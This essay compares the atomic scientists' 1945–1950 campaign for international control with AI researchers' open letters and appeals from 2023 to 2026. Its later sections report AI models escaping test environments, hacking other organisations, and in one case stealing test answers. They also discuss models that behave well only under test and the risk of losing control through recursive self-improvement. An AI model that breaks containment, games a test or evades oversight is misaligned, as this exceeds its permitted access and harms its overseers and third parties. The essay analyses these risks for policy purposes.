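# The atomic scientists' campaign of 1945–1950 and AI scientists' warnings: a comparison

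## What the atomic scientists argued and did, 1945 to 1950

The atomic scientists' movement was a campaign by former members of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. From autumn 1945 they formed associations, lobbied Congress and explained atomic energy to the public. They wanted civilians rather than the army to run atomic energy in the United States, and Congress agreed to this in 1946. They also wanted what people then called international control, meaning a binding multilateral authority over atomic weapons and the materials and plants needed to make them, but governments never agreed on it.

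The episode has drawn new interest because leading AI researchers have warned since 2023 that their own field could cause human extinction, and some of them have called for an international agency. Their warnings concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in almost every intellectual task. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, had already studied the years 1944 to 1951 for guidance on governing AI and similar technologies. They cautioned that the history is a single case that one large shock could have changed, so the reasoning and choices along the way are better evidence than the outcome.

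### The bomb and its makers

The Manhattan Project employed well over a hundred thousand people at its height and cost about two billion dollars. General Leslie Groves ran it for the army, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the weapons. Many of the senior scientists were refugees from fascist Europe, and most of them had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first.

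An atomic bomb releases its energy through a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split further nuclei, all within about a millionth of a second. In 1945, only two materials were usable for this. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to separate it by its slightly smaller mass. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so reactors at Hanford, Washington, made it from ordinary uranium. In lectures that The New York Review of Books later printed, Oppenheimer recalled that these plants struck the Danish physicist Niels Bohr as completely fantastic when he first heard of them in 1943.

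The physics was in the open literature by 1940. The hard part was getting ore and building enormous plants. Most of the scientists' later proposals followed from this. They thought that secrecy was hopeless and that inspectors could watch mines and factories.

### Warnings before Hiroshima

Bohr, one of the founders of quantum theory, escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and joined the project as an adviser. He was the first to press heads of government on the political problem. His main statement is a memorandum of 3 July 1944, and he published extracts from it in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950). He wrote that unless governments agreed in time on control of the new materials, any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". Control would require extraordinary openness, with universal access to scientific information and international oversight of every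 major technical enterprise, including military ones.

Bohr thought the timing of an approach to the Soviet Union mattered as much as its content. He wanted the United States and Britain to make it while the three countries were still allies and before anyone had a working bomb. In a second memorandum, written in March 1945, he warned that if they waited until competitive preparations were far advanced, the offer would look like an attempt at coercion, to which no great power would submit.

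Churchill met Bohr in May 1944, but by Oppenheimer's account the prime minister bickered with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr could hardly speak. Roosevelt received Bohr warmly in August. On 19 September, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the project with a view to an international agreement. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

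Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood the proposal. Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin first, and had not asked them to tell the world. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), written three days after the Hyde Park meeting, supports Oppenheimer's view. It records what Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, took Bohr's ideas to be: immediate disclosure, use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace that the British and Americans would keep by controlling the weapon themselves. The last of these is close to the opposite of what Bohr had written. That same month, Bush and his colleague James Conant advised the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years and that an international body should carry out inspections. So one of the best-informed officials in Washington had reached much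 of Bohr's position on his own, but did not recognise that Bohr held it.

The next warning came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, or Met Lab, where physicists had started the first reactor in December 1942. By 1944 the main effort had moved to other sites. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) traces the early doubts in Chicago to the time and distance this gave the scientists there. In July 1944 Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from industry, proposed a study of the field's future. On 18 November his committee delivered its *Prospectus on Nucleonics*, which historians call the Jeffries Report. The committee's members advocated an international organisation to prevent nuclear conflict, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

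That was a small part of a long document. In *Nucleonics*, a University of Chicago thesis based on the committee's papers, Eilbert (2025) found that the members were much occupied with how universities, government and industry should divide peacetime research. Some feared that the large corporations on the project wanted a monopoly. One, the theorist Lothar Nordheim, wrote that after the war "the only group with real information and no direct bias will be scientists". Eilbert argues that historians have read the Jeffries Report too much as a precursor to the later movement. The caution is fair, but the people involved clearly connect the two, since about ninety per cent of the Met Lab's scientists joined the Atomic Scientists of Chicago after the war.

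### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning (Nuclear Museum, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Arthur Compton, the Met Lab's director, briefed his staff the next day. By 11 June a committee of seven led by the Nobel laureate James Franck had completed a report. Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born chemist, drafted it, and Franck and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard were responsible for its emphasis on Japan.

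*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) rejected the ways in which the United States might protect itself without an international agreement. Secrecy would fail because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. Cornering the ore would fail because the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, was very unlikely to have no uranium of its own, even though the Western powers held the largest known deposits. Superior industry would produce more and bigger bombs, but these would not stop a surprise attack, and an enemy who expected to be outgunned would have more reason to strike first.

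The scientists estimated that within ten years a bomb with 20 kilograms of active material, of which 6 per cent actually split, would equal 20,000 tons of TNT and could destroy about three square miles of a city. (The estimate is sound, since 6 per cent of 20 kilograms is 1.2 kilograms, and that much uranium, fully split, releases roughly this energy.) A hundred such strikes, each on a well-chosen block of five square miles, would stagger the nation. Without an agreement, the only protection they could see was to scatter the population and industry of the big cities so widely that no 500 square miles of the country would be worth attacking. They admitted that this was drastic and said they had raised it to show what the alternative to an agreement would be.

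The advice on Japan followed from this reasoning. A country that secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly released it would struggle to persuade others that it sincerely wanted the weapon abolished. Franck and colleagues therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. They added a second argument for readers who saw no hope of international control. If an arms race was coming anyway, using the bomb early would start it sooner, so the United States would do better to wait and lengthen its lead. This argument made the case for restraint harder to dismiss as idealism, but it also put advice on how to compete in an arms race into the movement's founding document.

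The Franck Report's treatment of Soviet intentions is thin. Franck and his colleagues reasoned that every nation must dread the destruction of its cities, so only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, could prevent an agreement. They gave no evidence about what Stalin's government wanted from the bomb or what it would concede to reach an agreement.

The government did not take the advice, and military censors inked out some of the sentences. Some senior scientists also disagreed with it. A panel of four, including Oppenheimer, reported in June that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, though it recommended talking to the allies beforehand. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only that America had a new and powerful weapon. American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

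### The argument in premises

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and what they told audiences was largely the Franck Report without the passages on Japan. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An atomic bomb can destroy a city.
2. There is no lasting secret, so other countries will have the bomb within years.
3. There is no adequate defence against it.
4. Therefore only international control can give any country security.

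The bombing of Hiroshima had confirmed the first premise. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) had forecast a yield of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT per bomb. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000 tons and burned out more than four square miles.

The second claim was tested on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. Franck and colleagues had estimated that other nations would need three or four years from the first American demonstration to overcome the head start, and the Soviet Union took four. The test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the scientists' forecasts more accurate than those of Groves, who knew more about the project than almost anyone. However, the first Soviet weapon was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design Klaus Fuchs, a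 physicist at Los Alamos, had passed to Soviet agents. The 1949 test is therefore poor evidence for the independent rediscovery the scientists had stressed, but very good evidence that the monopoly would be short, which is what their argument depended on.

The third premise has also held, in the sense the scientists intended. No air defence of the period could have stopped enough bombers to save the cities, and defending against missiles proved even harder.

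A person could accept all three premises and reject the conclusion, because a country with no defense against atomic bombs may still be safe if its enemies fear retaliation. Franck and his colleagues had considered this objection and thought it weak, since an attacker could plant bombs in American cities in advance and set them off together, while American retaliation would have to come by air. That was reasonable in 1945. Later both superpowers put missiles in submarines and hardened silos, which could survive a first strike, and the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange. People still dispute whether deterrence or luck prevented one. Groves came close to accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion in April 1945, when he told Stimson that the country would be much safer, and world peace more likely, if America kept its lead.

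Much of the public also seems to have accepted the scientists' premises more readily than their remedy, international control. In surveys from September 1945, which Zaidi and Dafoe cite, about 90 per cent of Americans expected other countries to have the bomb before long, and about 70 per cent opposed sharing the secret with them. In October only 17 per cent favoured control through the United Nations Security Council.

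### The organisations

Within weeks of the Japanese surrender, scientists at the Manhattan Project's main sites formed associations, and scientists elsewhere joined the campaign. The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945) reported a statement in which 515 Harvard and MIT scientists who had done war research called for "international cooperation of an unprecedented kind".

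The site groups combined that autumn as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. It kept an office in Washington, briefed congressmen and supplied speakers to clubs, churches and schools. Its first major campaign was against the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the army strong influence over domestic atomic policy.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* began in Chicago in December 1945, with Rabinowitch as one of its two editors. It carried the movement's internal arguments as well as its message to outsiders. In July 1946 the editors printed both the American and the Soviet proposals for control.

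In March 1946 the Federation published *One World or None*, a cheap paperback of essays. Bohr, Einstein, Oppenheimer and Szilard contributed, and the book sold around a hundred thousand copies.

The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, founded in 1946, existed mainly to raise money for public education. Its chairman, Albert Einstein, had not worked in the Manhattan Project's laboratories, but he was the most famous scientist of the time. Other members included Szilard, the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Hans Bethe.

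These groups agreed on the danger but much less on what to do about it. Franck and his colleagues had already described the two options that divided the movement. They preferred an international authority able to make every resort to force impossible. Failing that, they thought nations could still conclude a specific agreement against a nuclear arms race. A paper agreement would not be enough, they argued, because no country could stake its existence on other countries' signatures. They therefore sketched two ways to control uranium. Resident agents could ration it at the mines, or inspectors could account for every pound of it.

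Oppenheimer worked on the narrower plan, an atomic authority. It became the basis of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote for the State Department. Einstein and Urey wanted world government. They reasoned that an atomic authority would last only as long as the peace. Once a great war began, the belligerents would throw out the inspectors and build bombs again, so war itself had to be abolished. Supporters of the atomic authority could answer that control of the bomb could not wait for a world constitution. Both points have force. The disagreement is over whether states that remain free to fight one another will leave a decisive weapon alone.

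Outsiders had trouble distinguishing the scientists' proposal for world government from their proposal for international inspection. *World War III Preview*, Time's review of *One World or None*, said that the scientists saw a world government strong enough to make war impossible as the only solution. The next sentence reported Szilard's belief that an international inspection system could prevent the production of bombs, a far smaller demand.

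Bohr belonged to neither camp. He had little interest in how agencies were designed and put openness first, because he thought no authority could work between governments that hid their laboratories and armies from each other. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr was unhappy even with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, because it was not based firmly enough on the rule that there must be no secrets.

### From the United Nations vote to the hydrogen bomb

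For a few months in 1946, official US policy was close to the movement's own proposals. The United States revised the Acheson-Lilienthal Report into the Baruch Plan and presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention effectively blocked the plan, because the Soviets could veto any action in the Security Council.

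Zaidi and Dafoe call this failure overdetermined because the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, distrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. They acknowledge that less historical work supports their account of the Soviet side. If they are right, better lobbying in Washington by the scientists would probably not have produced a treaty.

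Both bomb programmes continued throughout the talks. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. After the Soviet test that August, the argument in Washington moved to the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off the fusion of light nuclei and the yield has no fixed upper limit. Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build it. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gives 31 January 1950 as the date of Truman's decision to go ahead.

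By then the movement was much smaller. Many members had gone back to research, donations had fallen away, and loyalty investigations made public argument about atomic policy risky for a scientist's career. The Federation had lost much of its membership, and the Emergency Committee had stopped active work and would dissolve in 1951. The *Bulletin* survived but was short of money. On 9 June 1950, sixteen days before the Korean War began, Bohr addressed an open letter to the United Nations, after keeping his appeals private for six years. He asked again for an open world, in which every country would give the others full access to information about its social conditions and technical enterprises, including military preparations.

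## What AI scientists have warned of and asked for since 2023

Bohr turned to an open letter in 1950, after six years of private appeals, whereas AI scientists started with one. Since March 2023 they and the campaign groups that work with them have published about a dozen open letters and joint statements on the dangers of advanced AI. The names of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio appear on them repeatedly. Both helped to develop deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun.

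### The two letters of 2023

The earliest of these appeals was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks. It was dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the important developers, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write common safety rules requiring systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for other measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models), liability for harm and public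 money for safety research.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the news broke at the end of March, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later reached 31,810. The early list was unreliable because, as the Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted, people had maliciously added false names before the official release. CyberScoop later noted that the leading companies did not heed the request. Six months was a short time for the work the signatories had in mind, and they gave no method for checking that nobody was training a larger model in secret.

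In making their case, the signatories cited OpenAI's own statement that it might at some point be important for developers to limit the growth of the compute they used, and replied, "That point is now." They listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics as precedents, but did not mention atomic energy.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the one-sentence extinction statement, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, TIME reported. They included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then widely seen as the three most advanced AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023)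 also lists among the signatories professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

The sentence contains no request for any particular action, which helps explain why the head of a company and people who wanted to restrain that company could both sign it. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb". That description fits Bohr's memoranda and the discussions at the Met Lab, not the public campaign after Hiroshima. The parallel is apt in timing but discouraging, because those conversations were secret and neither Roosevelt nor Churchill acted on them.

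### Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Within months of the extinction statement, AI scientists from rival countries began issuing joint appeals through a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The atomic scientists never managed to do this with their Soviet colleagues in the 1940s. Only a small group of senior people signs each statement, but the signers have included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao, who was China's first Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.

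The participants first met near Oxford in October 2023. They concluded that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They asked governments to act domestically by monitoring large data centres, tracking AI incidents, requiring independent audits of developers, and requiring registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies.

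In Beijing in March 2024, the group turned to red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do or be used to do. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024) summarises the statement as a call for domestic regulation and international collaboration to enforce these limits. One red line concerned systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.

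According to Fortune (2024), the Venice statement of September 2024 added a two-stage plan for new institutions. Each country would first set up an authority to respond to AI incidents and risks within its borders, and these authorities would cooperate. In the long term, a new international body would ensure that states adopted a minimum of "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires". A tripwire here is a level of capability that triggers further safety measures once a model reaches it.

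The Dialogues' page, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, sets out the three parts the programme had by the Shanghai meeting of July 2025. Developers would have to test models rigorously and monitor them before and after release. States would agree on red lines that others could verify, and an international body would coordinate standards and checking. Researchers would work on systems designed to be safe from the start.

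Some of the same people had made the case to other scientists in May 2024, in the *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Hinton, Yao and Russell were among its authors. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) quoted Russell as calling it "utterly reckless" to raise the capabilities of such systems before anyone understood how to make them safe.

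These texts are good evidence that senior scientists in both countries see the same danger, but weak evidence of the two governments' views. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed on something much narrower, that humans and not AI should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

### Red lines and a prohibition, 2025

Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York. It asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the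 Chinese AI company Z.ai.

The organisers deliberately left scientists and diplomats to define the red lines. Some of their examples are uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others are behaviours of AI systems, such as self-replicating without human authorisation and failing to shut down at once when people lose control. They suggest enforcing the red lines through a treaty, national licensing laws and a technical body that would verify compliance, modelled on organisations like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

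This was the first major appeal with a date by which anyone could judge it. However, the organisers aimed for less than the text of the call suggests. By the end of 2026, they hoped for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing governments that would start them. At the UN in September 2026, world leaders called for pacing and coordination, but Aguirre (2026) replied in *Statement* that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

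On 22 October 2025, a month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute published a stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* reported that more than 800 public figures had signed at the launch. Many people who are neither scientists nor public figures have since signed, and the institute's pages have given totals of 71,390 and 134,015.

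The coalition was unusually wide. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Hinton and Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. In a poll the institute also published, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, took this to mean that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His claim goes beyond the finding, since a person may want regulation without holding any view on superintelligence.

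Signatories did not all understand "prohibition" the same way. Russell said that the proposal was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, argued that any reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development for the next few years, because it would forbid only steps with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. The statement does not settle the matter, nor does it specify who would enforce the prohibition or decide when scientists have reached a consensus.

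### The appeals of 2026

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, trade unions, churches and campaign groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. The endorsers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. These organisations brought the campaign large memberships that were not based on expertise in AI.

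Four months later, people from the AI campaign and the older campaign against nuclear weapons met at an assembly on AI and nuclear war. It was held from 14 to 16 July at the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo and drew more than 200 people, Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Participants included nuclear weapons experts, religious leaders, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counted 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations. The physicist Daniel Holz, who chairs the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, spoke when the participants presented their declaration in Rome.

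The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) asked governments, companies and international organisations to make a "coordinated slowdown" of frontier AI possible by setting up shared means of verification and evaluation. It opposed fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, unless people can monitor and halt the process. It also called for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command and launch systems, and for negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons. It was more cautious about new institutions for AI, and asked for further research and dialogue.

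The declaration ends with a line from the manifesto that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued against nuclear war in 1955: "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". In the declaration's preamble, the participants wrote that the world had a chance in the 1940s to avoid permanent nuclear fear, and "We failed". The Center for AI Safety had drawn the opposite lesson in 2023, when it told the press that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each reading fits part of the record. International control failed in 1946, but states later agreed to treaties, so the lesson depends on the period considered.

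On 28 July 2026, less than two weeks after the assembly, employees of the AI companies published their own appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories by the end of the first day, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Clarke later put the number at more than 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, had already asked their companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to silence criticism about risk, as The Hill reported.

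The employees warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down later. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune (2026).

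People with different views on a slowdown signed the same wording, as the comments they added show. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* prints a selection. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban might become urgent in the near future. By a rough count that Mowshowitz reproduced, which took staff totals from LinkedIn profiles, the signatories made up about 4 per cent of staff at the three largest companies, with 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google's AI division. These shares are small, but the list was strongest among the companies' most senior people.

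Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted far more, complained that the text was too soft. He said experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement with how much the bridge might improve commuting. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because a blunter text would have lost many of the people whose names mattered most.

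On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published a narrower letter about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. That summer several companies had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the scientists wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also asked for an international body to set common containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually be public. Six large companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House a month earlier, but the scientists thought voluntary commitments were not enough.

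The scientists wrote that without immediate changes, future incidents would be "far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure" (quoted in BNN Bloomberg, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn*, 2026). They recommended airgapping, or physically disconnecting a computer from the internet. LeCun did not sign the letter. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that it grew out of conversations between AI researchers and computer security specialists (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*, 2026). That may be why it reads more like safety engineers' advice than the earlier appeals do.

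On 23 November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported new demands for a halt to the AI race after a Meta chief warned that "superintelligence is arriving". One congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to give warnings before Congress regulated the industry.

### How the requests changed

The table sorts the main appeals by what their signatories asked for and who would have to act.

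| Appeal | Kind of request | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause, with standards to follow | AI companies, or governments if they refused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Attention | Nobody in particular |
| International Dialogues, 2023 to 2025 | Standards, and from 2024 an institution | National governments, later an international body |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | Prohibition of specific uses and behaviours | Governments, by the end of 2026 |
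| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until two conditions are met | Not specified |
| Nobel laureates' assembly, July 2026 | The means for a coordinated slowdown, and limits on self-improvement | Governments, companies and international organisations |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The means for a later slowdown | The US government, with other countries |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Standards and an institution | Developers at once, governments later |

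The clearest change over this period was in who was supposed to act. In March 2023 the signatories of the pause letter hoped that a handful of companies would stop voluntarily. By 2026 almost every appeal called on governments and international bodies instead, on the assumption that the companies would not. The demands did not grow steadily more ambitious. The pause letter already mentioned regulators, audits and the tracking of compute, and the most sweeping demand, the prohibition of superintelligence, came in the middle of the period.

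The idea of slowing down also returned in a different form. In 2023, the call came mostly from outsiders, who asked the companies to pause at a fixed threshold for a fixed time. In 2026, more than a thousand people inside the companies asked a government to help develop the means to pause, without setting a date or threshold. They had learned from the failure of the pause letter, which assumed that a verifiable pause was already possible. But their request is also much easier to grant than a request for restraint, because a government could fund verification research for years without slowing AI development.

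The proposal for an international body also became more concrete. The Venice statement had left the body to the long term. In October 2026 the scientists described two tasks it could begin with, setting a containment standard and keeping a register of failures, and cited incidents it would already have had to record. But this proposal was narrower. A body that sets rules for test environments would do nothing about an AI system that becomes dangerous after release, or about the pace at which companies build more capable ones. The Franck Report had offered a similar choice between an authority that could make war impossible and a specific agreement on atomic arms. AI scientists have not divided as firmly over this choice as the physicists did, partly because the same people sign both kinds of appeal. Hinton and Bengio, for example, supported a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025 and a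 containment standard in 2026.

### The AI argument in premises

Behind most of these texts lies a common argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human control.
2. No known method makes such systems reliably safe.
3. Competition prevents any one developer from stopping.
4. Therefore states must agree on limits.

The case that AI may exceed human control is partly a forecast. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described the route they fear most. An AI system that can do the work of AI researchers can help build a more capable successor, which does the same work faster and builds the next one. The people who now check each step would have less time to do so and would understand less of what they were checking. Nobody has seen this process run to its end, and the signatories wrote only that there was "a real risk" of it.

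The rest of the case comes from incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models, without being told to, broke out of a test environment and hacked another company to steal the answers to a test. This shows that a developer can temporarily lose control of a model, but not that people could permanently lose control of a more capable one. OpenAI had also removed the models' usual safeguards for the test. A sceptic can fairly treat the episode as a failure of computer security. The reply is that if developers cannot contain the models of 2026, they have little reason to expect to contain stronger ones.

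The claim that no reliable safety method exists is about current knowledge. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said in a comment that Mowshowitz printed that people can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". A model's behaviour emerges from training and is not written line by line by developers. Good behaviour in a test therefore has several possible explanations, including that the model behaves well only in situations that resemble tests. Some future method might solve this problem, and the superintelligence statement allows for that by making the prohibition conditional.

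The testimony that competition prevents any one developer from stopping is strong because it comes from the people under pressure. The employees wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. The same article reports that OpenAI paused its own training after the July incident, so one developer can evidently stop for a while. The argument requires only the weaker claim that no developer can stop for long without losing the lead to a less careful rival.

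These premises justify an agreement between states only if such an agreement could work. If nobody can tell whether a rival is secretly training a larger model, a treaty would restrain only those who keep it. The employees conceded that the world lacks the tools to detect this, which is why they asked for them. A person might also accept all three premises and prefer strict national laws, or want the most careful country to get so far ahead that it can slow down without losing its lead.

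### Beside the argument of 1945

The physicists' argument had the same number of steps, and most of them have a counterpart.

| 1945 | AI since 2023 | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| An atomic bomb can destroy a city | AI systems may come to exceed human control | No. One described a working weapon, the other is part forecast |
| There is no adequate defence | No known method makes such systems reliably safe | In form, but researchers could change the second |
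| There is no lasting secret, so others will have the bomb within years | Competition prevents any one developer from stopping | Largely |
| Only international control can give security | States must agree on limits | Yes, though the AI appeals differ on which limits |

The two campaigns differ most in their opening claim. By the time the atomic scientists addressed the public, atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and the danger needed no proof. The movement's founding documents were also forecasts, since Bohr wrote in 1944 and Franck's committee in June 1945, before anyone had tested a bomb. But these forecasts were unusually good. Any competent physicist could repeat the Franck Report's estimate of a bomb's power, and the yield at Hiroshima fell within the range that Groves had forecast.

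AI scientists have no calculation like this. They can measure what present models do and how quickly the results improve, but they have no accepted theory for deriving a probability of losing control from those measurements. Without one, one would expect estimates to vary as widely as those Soares cites, which range from 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. This does not mean the danger is small, but warnings about it have to rely more on expert authority than they did in 1945, when a doubter could check the physics or look at photographs of Hiroshima. Outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose about the incidents, which is a good reason for the public register that the scientists asked for in October 2026.

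The physicists' claim about defence was that a country could not protect itself from a weapon in someone else's hands. They thought this would stay true, so they wanted control to be permanent. AI scientists' similar-sounding claim about safety is that developers do not know how to govern their own systems, and many of these scientists are working to change that. A limit on superintelligence could therefore end once the research succeeds, as the 2025 statement provides.

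This also affects deterrence, the main argument for accepting the physicists' premises but rejecting their conclusion. Fear of retaliation may keep a government from using a bomb, but it does not make an AI system obey the company that built it. A state could still threaten its rivals to stop them from building dangerous systems, but that would be a way of enforcing limits rather than a substitute for them.

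The two arguments are closest on competition, where the AI scientists have the easier task. The physicists had to persuade officials that a monopoly would soon end, whereas no one has a monopoly on frontier AI. Several American companies are racing one another, and Chinese developers publish some of their best models for anyone to download.

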